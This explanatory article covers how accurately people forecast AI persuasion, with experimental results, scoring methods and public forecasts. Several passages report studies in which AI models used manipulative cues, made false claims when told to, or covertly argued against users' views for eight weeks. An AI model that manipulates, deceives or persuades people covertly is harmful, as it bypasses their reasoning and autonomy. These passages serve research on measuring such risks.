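# How accurately people forecast the persuasive power of AI

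## What a forecast of AI persuasion predicts, and how it is scored

A forecast of AI persuasion is a prediction of how far artificial intelligence will change what people believe or do. It usually concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write a campaign message or argue with a voter by text. For years people had little evidence to check such predictions against, but researchers have since run experiments with tens of thousands of participants, and anyone can now compare some of the predictions with measured results. Some predictions underestimated AI, which had beaten expert human persuaders in experiments by 2026, and others overestimated it, including warnings about its effect on the 2024 elections.

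Those two facts are compatible because they concern different quantities. A forecast of "AI persuasion" could be about the effect of one conversation on the person who has it, the gap between AI and human persuaders, the effect on people's behavior, or the effect on a whole society. The forecaster has to choose one of these before anyone can score the forecast.

### How an experiment produces a number

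The effect of a single conversation is the easiest to measure. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a standard design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Each participant rated a British policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100, then had a text chat of two to ten turns with a randomly assigned partner. In the treatment groups, an AI or a human argued for the stance. In the control group, ChatGPT-4o chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. Everyone then rated the stance again.

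A persuasive effect is the average change in attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, compared with a control group. If the treatment group finishes at an average of 61 on a 0 to 100 scale and the control group at 51, the conversation had a persuasive effect of 10 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one step on the scale.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a gap at the end must come from the conversation or from chance, and large samples keep the part due to chance small. Comparison with a control group accounts for anything else that can change a rating, such as second thoughts on seeing the question again. The first rating shows where each person began, which lets researchers remove much of the noise from the comparison, but some experiments omit it. In one described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels,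 Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, against 43.5% of those who had read a supporting article by GPT-3, an early language model. The effect was therefore 19.1 pp.

The measured effect depends partly on what the control group does, which varies between studies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group information cards that favoured one side, so it measured what a conversation with an AI adds to one-sided reading. That effect should be smaller than the effect of the same conversation measured against a neutral chat. The treatment also varies, and may be a conversation or a static message, meaning a text or video that does not respond to the person reading or watching it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and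 colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats and found that conversations with AI moved people 41% to 52% more than 200-word messages from AI did.

An average effect also doesn't show how the change is spread across people. An effect of 10 pp could mean that everyone shifted by 10 points, or that a fifth of people shifted by 50 and the rest didn't move. Susceptibility is how far a given attempt at influence moves a given person or group. Researchers can estimate it for groups but cannot observe it in one person, because they can't see how the same person would respond both with and without the conversation.

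People's ratings of how persuasive a message seems are a poor substitute for measuring its effect. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that the two rarely correlate, and they criticise OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for relying on such ratings when it assessed the persuasion risk of its o1 model.

### AI against humans, actions, and whole societies

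Whether AI persuades better than people depends on the difference between their effects, which varies with the people chosen for comparison. In the experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an AI lead of 8.2 pp over members of the public and 4.6 pp over elite competitive debaters. AI can also have a large effect without outperforming people. Chen and colleagues' chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 pp, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by about the same amount.

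Behaviour needs its own forecast because changes in attitude may not predict it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to people about real petitions and recorded who then signed with a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. With only 15 data points, the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation, but the second experiment, with eight persuasion strategies, gave a similarly weak 0.18. Attitudes also moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

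The shared unit makes these results look more alike than they are. On an attitude scale, a 10 pp effect means that the average response shifts by a tenth of the scale. In a petition study, it means that ten more people in a hundred sign. In a test where participants could give away a £1 bonus, it means that they give ten pence more on average.

A forecast of persuasion across a whole society also needs to account for reach, the share of the intended audience that receives a message and attends to it. Paid experiments guarantee reach, but outside them it can be tiny. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 conversations reached two statements by the user, a rate of 0.9%. At that rate, an effect of 5 pp among those who talk to the chatbot becomes about 0.04 pp across everyone who saw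 the advertisement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and attention the hard one.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion even more broadly, to include mass persuasion, capturing attention, building relationships and deception. By that definition, Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional, while accepting that AI beats professionals in the laboratory. Linch bases this low ranking mostly on a general impression of how little AI persuasion shows up in the world, so it is a judgement about impact and prevalence as much as skill.

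### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat manipulation as one part of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons that they can weigh and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction but warns that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

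What a forecaster counts depends on where they draw that line. If manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, they should count attempts, but if the worry is bad results, they should count changed beliefs and decisions. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. They recorded how often a model used manipulative cues (propensity) and how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed (efficacy). Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so "models will become more manipulative" is two forecasts, and one can come true without the other. A persuasive effect in percentage points measures efficacy, but it doesn't separate honest from dishonest means, because people who changed their minds may have met a manipulative cue and a sound argument in the same chat.

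### Scoring a forecast

The four main kinds of forecast are a probability ("a 40% chance"), a point estimate ("9 percentage points"), a range ("90% sure it's between 5 and 14 percentage points") and a ranking ("a chat will beat a video").

A point estimate is the simplest forecast to score. The score is the absolute difference between the forecast and the result, averaged over many questions. A ranking can be scored by the number of pairs it puts in the right order. In the petition study, a prompt that combined all the strategies raised signing most (23.7 percentage points), followed by a prompt to help people plan the act (21.2), one that built up from small commitments (20.6) and, last of the eight, one that supplied information about the issue (16.2). A forecaster who knew that information works best on attitudes might have ranked the information prompt first and the other three in the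 correct order. That forecaster would get three of the six pairs right, the same as random guessing would on average.

For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\frac{(f_1 - o_1)^2 + (f_2 - o_2)^2 + \dots + (f_N - o_N)^2}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

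A real pair of forecasts shows how it works. For 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. The median answer was 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the corresponding question, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, stood at 15%. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework that April, so nobody could score either number. Had the question survived, these were the possible scores:

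| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 |
| 15% | (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225 | (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 |

The lower forecast scores a little better if the event does not happen and much worse if it does. Which forecast has the better expected score depends on the true chance, *p*. A forecaster who states *f* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², or *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The forecast does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A forecast of 15% beats one of 40% on average whenever the true chance is below 27.5%, the midpoint between them. A single outcome cannot show which forecaster had the better judgement.

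With many outcomes, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 40% of the events that a forecaster gives a 40% chance should occur. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster is skilled. Suppose 30 of 100 possible events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another gives 60 of the events a 10% chance, and 6 of those happen. The same forecaster gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 24 of those happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.15, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

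A forecaster's 90% ranges can be scored by counting how many of them contain the actual results. Out of 20 ranges, about 18 should. Chance affects the count, but if each range truly had a 90% chance of containing the result, 15 or fewer would do so only about 4% of the time. This assumes that the questions are independent, which 20 questions about one chatbot in one experiment are not, since a surprise on one is likely to be a surprise on most.

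A set of forecasts can sometimes be shown to be overconfident before the result is known. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on thirty questions about the future of AI. One was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges for that question were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result fell inside more than half of them.

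A forecaster could capture almost any result by answering "between 0 and 100%", so the score also has to penalize wide ranges. One standard method takes the width of a 90% range and adds 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, with lower scores being better. If an effect turns out to be 13 percentage points, a range of 5 to 12 scores 7 + 20 = 27, and a range of 2 to 20 scores 18.

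### Bias, scatter and overconfidence

A group's forecasts can be wrong because its members disagree or because they share an error. Suppose the true effect is 8 pp. Five forecasters say 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and another five say 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The average squared error is similar, 18 for the first group and 16.4 for the second. The first group's forecasts are widely scattered, but their average is exactly right. The second group has a systematic bias, an error its members share, so its average is still 4 pp too low. Scatter is visible in the forecasts themselves, but detecting bias requires a result to compare them with. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a survey experiment's effect would survive in real video advertising, the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Those answers are widely scattered, but the scatter doesn't show whether the median is too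 high or too low.

Forecasters also misjudge themselves. Overconfidence covers three separate errors, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), told apart in a review of older psychological research that had nothing to do with AI:

- Overestimation is rating one's own performance too high. A student believes that she got five quiz questions right and in fact got three.
- Overplacement is rating oneself too high relative to others. A student thinks that his score was the best in the class when half the class did better.
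- Overprecision is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Asked for the length of the Nile, people give 90% ranges that are too narrow; on questions of this kind, such ranges contain the truth less than half the time.

People can show one of these three kinds of overconfidence without the others. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision was the most persistent of the three. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people judge AI-generated video, participants guessed their own accuracy almost perfectly on average but placed themselves about 13 percentile points too high among their peers. Their certainty about each video also closely matched their accuracy, but that measure cannot cleanly separate overprecision from overestimation,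 because being too sure of one answer is the same as overrating one's performance on it. To separate the two, Moore and Healy ask people about their score over a whole set of questions.

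## The starting point: how persuasive AI is in experiments

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much one text conversation, usually about ten minutes long, persuades a paid survey participant. In the most demanding test so far, such a conversation moved opinions on policy by 13 to 14 percentage points. Other experiments have found effects from about 3 points to more than 20. Much of that variation is related to the model, topic, format and comparison group, which a forecaster can find out before making a forecast.

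### AI against expert persuaders

In the most demanding test, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debaters and other skilled humans. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The persuaders were six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 295 humans. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy stances, and the fourth measured donations.

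The human persuaders included three groups chosen for their skill or experience. The "selected laypeople" came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the policy stances that everyone would argue, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 persuasive conversations.

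Compared with a neutral chat, random laypeople moved opinions by 4.7 percentage points, the canvassers by 6.9, the selected laypeople by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. AI moved them by about 13.9 points, averaged over the first two experiments. AI's published leads over the human groups, such as 4.6 points over the debaters, come from an analysis that pools all three attitude experiments, and they imply an AI effect closer to 12.9 points.

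There is little evidence that any individual human was more persuasive than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the largest was 9.9 pp. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide an outlier. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were higher than AI's by a statistically significant margin, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as AI. AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Among participants who began by opposing a stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

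In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to give and drew larger gifts from those who did. The stakes were small, though, and people may be more willing to give away a pound they have just received from a researcher than to commit to a monthly direct debit.

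### What remains months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policy stances 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, and by then neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

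In an earlier, shorter follow-up, part of their 2025 study of what makes conversational AI persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people one month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The two follow-ups used different models and issues, so their results can't be treated as points on one decay curve, but together they suggest that more than half of the effect disappears within weeks and most of the rest within a year. A forecast should therefore specify when the attitude is measured. Reasonable first guesses are 13 pp straight after a chat and 2 pp for the same attitude ten months later.

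### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for conditions in which humans could be as persuasive as the AI. First they coached 43 of the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and reviewed their own transcripts. These showed how far each conversation had shifted the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and contained more facts. Their effect of 9.7 pp was the highest of any human group, but the estimated gain from coaching was only 1.0 pp and could easily be due to chance.

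Without limits, the AI answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Forecasts should therefore take the channel into account. If a campaign can only send short text messages, an estimate for AI should start nearer 10 pp than 14, before allowing for people who never reply.

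### The claim-counting explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that AI is more persuasive than humans because its length and speed let it fit more fact-checkable claims into a conversation, meaning statements that someone could look up and find true or false. An automated system counted about 37 of these claims in a normal AI conversation and about 12 when the AI was limited to a human debater's length and speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts the same) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Participants' ratings also fit the explanation. The slowed AI scored about 12 points lower than the normal AI for the strength of its arguments and for how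 much people had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for being enjoyable and understanding.

This evidence is suggestive, but nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The handicap changed length, speed and claims together. Some other difference between the groups can also produce a very strong correlation across 13 group averages. One comparison fits the explanation badly. The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, yet the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters, going by the published figures, made fewer than 5. Evidently, each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters did something else well.

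Even if the number of claims does drive persuasion, it could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its items. The claims don't seem to need to be true. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

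In the 2025 study, researchers randomly assigned AI models one of eight sets of instructions. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to be a by-product rather than a source of persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

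### Models, instructions and formats

The 2025 study is also the best source on which features of an AI system change its persuasive effect, with 76,977 responses on 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models of very different sizes. The persuasive effect rose by about 1.6 pp with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, although earlier work had found little gain from larger models when they wrote single messages. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 pp.

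Post-training can also make a small model much more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that one each time. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 pp to 9 pp, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common theme in warnings about AI persuasion, added only 0.4 pp on average and never more than 1 pp. The researchers estimated that the best combination of the methods they tried would move people by 15.9 pp, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 pp.

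Not all of these results hold across models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people in the United States. They reused the exact instruction to supply facts and evidence, and in their first experiment it made no difference overall. It made Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive, but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Forecasters who predict that a particular prompt will work should therefore specify the model.

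The same experiment compared AI with campaign advertising. Conversations with AI raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by an average of 20.3 pp, against 13.5 pp for a short video of a human advocate. They raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 pp, against an estimated 5.9 pp for an advertisement. That estimate comes from an earlier study because a technical fault left the experiment's own video blank. The effect varied less among the four models than between the two issues. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive on both, at 22.4 pp on tuition and 15.9 pp on the minimum wage. The least persuasive were Grok 4 on tuition (18.8 pp) and GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage (11.7 pp).

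In 2025 Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that a chatbot and a video were about equally effective on the tuition question, so AI seems to have become more persuasive than advertising with newer models. But a chat of seven turns, with about 600 words from the AI, gives a participant far more material than a video of under a minute. The result for the newer chatbots shows that they beat advertisements, which is useful to a campaign choosing between the two, but it can't show that they argue better than the people in the advertisements.

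The evidence on dialogue is also mixed. In the British experiments, conversations were clearly more persuasive than static messages. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial American issues in which neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This doesn't rule out a modest advantage for dialogue, but it is a reason not to expect the British result everywhere.

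### Candidates are harder than policies

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change people's support for candidates in three national elections. Participants rated their preference from 0 (firmly for one candidate) to 100 (firmly for the other), then talked to a chatbot that backed one of the two. They knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The chatbots produced a gap of 2.9 pp in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

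Forecasters can easily misread these figures because they compare people who talked to opposing chatbots, with no neutral chat as a baseline. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, or about 1.5 pp in the United States and 5 pp in the other two countries. These halved figures are the ones comparable to the 13.9 pp for British policy issues, and they are much smaller.

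The topic probably explains much of this. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans had known Donald Trump as a politician for nine years, so one chat could add little to what they knew. The same researchers also tested AI on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic substances. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot that argued for the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than a control group. The comparison included only 99 people, so the figure is rough, but it is in line with results for policy issues elsewhere.

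Lin and colleagues also told some of the chatbots in Canada and Poland to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between opposing chatbots then fell to about 4.2 pp in Canada and 2.2 pp in Poland. Together with the mixed results of asking for more facts, this suggests that removing facts weakens a chatbot's case more reliably than asking for more strengthens it. Many models already supply plenty of facts without being asked.

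### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders into one average, using seven studies with 17,422 participants. Because the studies used different scales, it expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no sign that either was more persuasive.

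This evidence barely overlaps with the experiments with debaters, which it seems to contradict. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used static messages, where AI's speed gave it no advantage because a person with an afternoon to write 200 words can include as many facts as a machine can. Some of the studies also measured how persuasive readers found a message, which is a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

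The results also varied widely, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average of zero could therefore easily combine settings where AI is more persuasive than people with settings where it is less persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these by analysing the model, the format and the topic together. They found that AI did 0.49 standard deviations worse relative to people in static messages than in dialogues. But they estimated five effects from only 12 data points, and the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise.

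The meta-analysis fairly summarized the evidence in mid-2025, but that evidence was out of date in less than a year. A forecaster who used its average to predict the contest that began that October would have expected no gap between AI and humans, and would have been wrong by 4.6 percentage points for the debaters and 8.2 for random laypeople.

### Attitudes and actions

Every figure so far, except the donations, measures what people say they think. In the petition experiments, with 14,779 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing.

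The explanation based on facts and claims fits changes in attitudes but not petition signing. In the first petition experiment, the groups that reported learning most from the conversation also changed their attitudes most, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15. Instructing the AI to supply information about the issue had nearly three times the effect of other instructions on support for a petition, but about the same effect on signing it.

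The choice of strategy had relatively little effect on signatures. All eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by 16 to 24 percentage points, whereas their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. A forecaster who doesn't know how an AI will argue can therefore be more confident about signatures than about attitudes, at least for an action as easy as signing a petition. Harder tasks may be different. In the first experiment, people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the charity behind the petition. AI persuasion raised the average by only 2.3 clicks, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

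### When nobody arranges the conversation

All of these experiments paid people to have a conversation about the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. In one randomly assigned group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

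Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Part of the reason is that 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added features to the site to bring up economic news. But even among people who did see the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open chat, and a passing remark in a conversation about something else may be a weak form of persuasion.

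The open conversation also helps explain why other studies report effects of different sizes. It moved the average answer by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12% of the scale's range. When the researchers instead counted how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, the same conversation made a difference of 21 percentage points, because a small shift can move many people from "neutral" to "support". Chen, Kalla and Le also counted supporters, which is probably one reason their effects look larger than those measured on a 0 to 100 scale. If a question doesn't specify the scale, 12 and 21 could both be correct answers.

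The table gives the main effect sizes, with the comparison that each one depends on.

| Outcome | Effect | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy attitude after one AI chat (0–100 scale) | 13.9 pp | Neutral chat | Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders |
| The same, with human persuaders | Debaters 8.3 pp, canvassers 6.9, laypeople 4.7 | Neutral chat | As above |
| The same, with AI, 5–10 months later | 1.9 pp | Neutral chat | As above |
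| Share of a £1 bonus donated | AI 21.3 pp, canvassers 6.6 | Neutral chat | As above |
| Share of people holding the view AI argued for | 20.3 pp (tuition), 13.6 (minimum wage) | No persuasion | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Candidate preference (0–100 scale) | US 2.9 pp, Canada 10.0, Poland 9.9 | Chatbot for the other candidate | Lin and colleagues |
| AI's lead over humans in studies up to May 2025 | 0.02 standard deviations | Human persuaders | Hölbling and colleagues |
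| Signing a real petition | 12.8 and 19.7 pp | Neutral chat | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions |
| Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month | 1 pp (eight weeks, hidden), 21 pp (one open chat) | Ordinary chatbot use; neutral chat | Velez and colleagues |

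## Writing a forecast that can be checked, with the public forecasts so far

Few people have made public forecasts of AI persuasion, and no major tournament or survey seems to have scored one. The best known, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is too vague to score. A more precise question, about OpenAI's risk ratings, had a deadline and an obvious source for the answer, but OpenAI dropped the rating before the deadline.

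### Altman's "superhuman persuasion"

In October 2023 Altman wrote on X that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", a remark that Lee (2023) reported the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", which nothing could prove wrong, since almost anything might. The rest is a prediction about the order of two events, with no date for either. It would be wrong if AI became superhuman at general intelligence first, or only slightly later than at persuasion, but checking this requires a definition of "superhuman".

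The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues satisfy some readings of the word and not others.

| Reading of "superhuman" | Result in the 2026 experiments | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than ordinary people | AI led random laypeople by 8.2 pp | Yes |
| Better than experts | AI led elite debaters by 4.6 pp and canvassers by 5.9 pp | Yes, in text |
| Better than every human | None of the 275 people tested was reliably better | Not shown |
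| Better with the same time and number of words | AI tied with coached debaters | No |
| Better months later | AI led by 1.5 pp after 5 to 10 months | Yes, but narrowly |
| Able to persuade almost anyone | 52% of initial opponents still didn't support the stance | No |

On the third reading, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a less than 0.1% chance that another person from any of their groups would beat AI. This estimate applies to people like those they tested, who were all strangers to the person they were persuading. The researchers accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that a message from a friend or a doctor can be unusually persuasive.

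The last reading sets a high bar, close to OpenAI's own. Two months after Altman's post, the company published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks. It reserved the top level of persuasion risk, "Critical", for a model that could get "almost anyone" to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest, and called this a "superhuman persuasive threat". That definition includes no comparison with humans, so an AI could be more persuasive than anyone who has ever lived and still not meet it.

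"General intelligence" is no easier to define. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. That was only about a year after the experiments with debaters began. Someone who treats research mathematics as the test of general intelligence could say that persuasion came first, but not "well before", while someone who requires AI to be better than people at every task would say that the gap between the two is still growing.

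If "superhuman" means better than the best specialists available, as it usually does for chess programs, AI is now superhuman at persuading strangers by text. On that definition, the order of events Altman predicted looks right so far. But he could have claimed success on several other readings too, so he deserves less credit than if his forecast could clearly have failed.

Later statements have been no easier to check. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk expects "so many people" to get "one-shotted" (roughly, overwhelmed at the first attempt) by super-persuasive superintelligences, but gives no date or number. By October 2025, Altman was more concerned about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, as he said in the interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations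 with Tyler, 2025). Experiments with an AI instructed to persuade can't test that concern. Testing it would require comparing people's views before and after long use of an ordinary chatbot, with a control group that didn't use one.

### A question about OpenAI's own rating

The AI Digest survey of 421 people avoided the word "superhuman" by asking about a published rating. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on Persuasion" (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). A pre-mitigation score rates the system before the company adds safeguards. OpenAI had rated its o1-preview model Medium.

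In the 2023 framework, OpenAI defined Medium as the persuasiveness of typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. High meant the persuasiveness of a "country-wide change agent", a term it didn't explain. The experiments with debaters show that AI has since passed the Medium standard, but nobody has measured how persuasive a country-wide change agent is.

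The survey didn't need to define the term, because OpenAI would do so when it rated its models. This made the question easy to score, but it also meant forecasting the company's decisions. For the answer to be yes, a model had to be persuasive enough, and OpenAI had to test it, judge that it met the standard, publish the rating and keep the category. The company also had a reason to avoid a High rating, because its rules let it release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards.

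The 15% on Metaculus doesn't show that its forecasters were more sceptical than the survey's respondents, whose median was 40%, because the two numbers come from different times. In February 2025, while the category still existed, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* showed 52%, though only 11 people had made forecasts and the number had moved by 12 points in a week. In July 2026 Metaculus showed 15% and still no outcome. OpenAI had removed the category in between, which gave forecasters good reason to lower the number whatever they thought of the models, so the drop doesn't mean they had come to think AI less persuasive.

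### Why OpenAI removed the category

The removal came with a new version of the framework in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company limits the framework to risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To qualify for tracking, a risk must also meet five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI's ability to the harm.
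- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the size above.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once it is under way.

OpenAI concludes that persuasion risks don't meet its criteria but doesn't say which one they fail. The size of the harm can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 version included persuasion and had a very similar definition of catastrophe. The last two criteria look harder to meet, because propaganda existed before 2021, and a shift in public opinion usually takes time and gives opponents a chance to respond. Measurement should be less of an obstacle, at least for the effect of a single conversation.

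The company also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It points to its work on standards for labelling the origin of digital content and its support for state laws on the subject. OpenAI adds in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage rules, rather than as a core risk.

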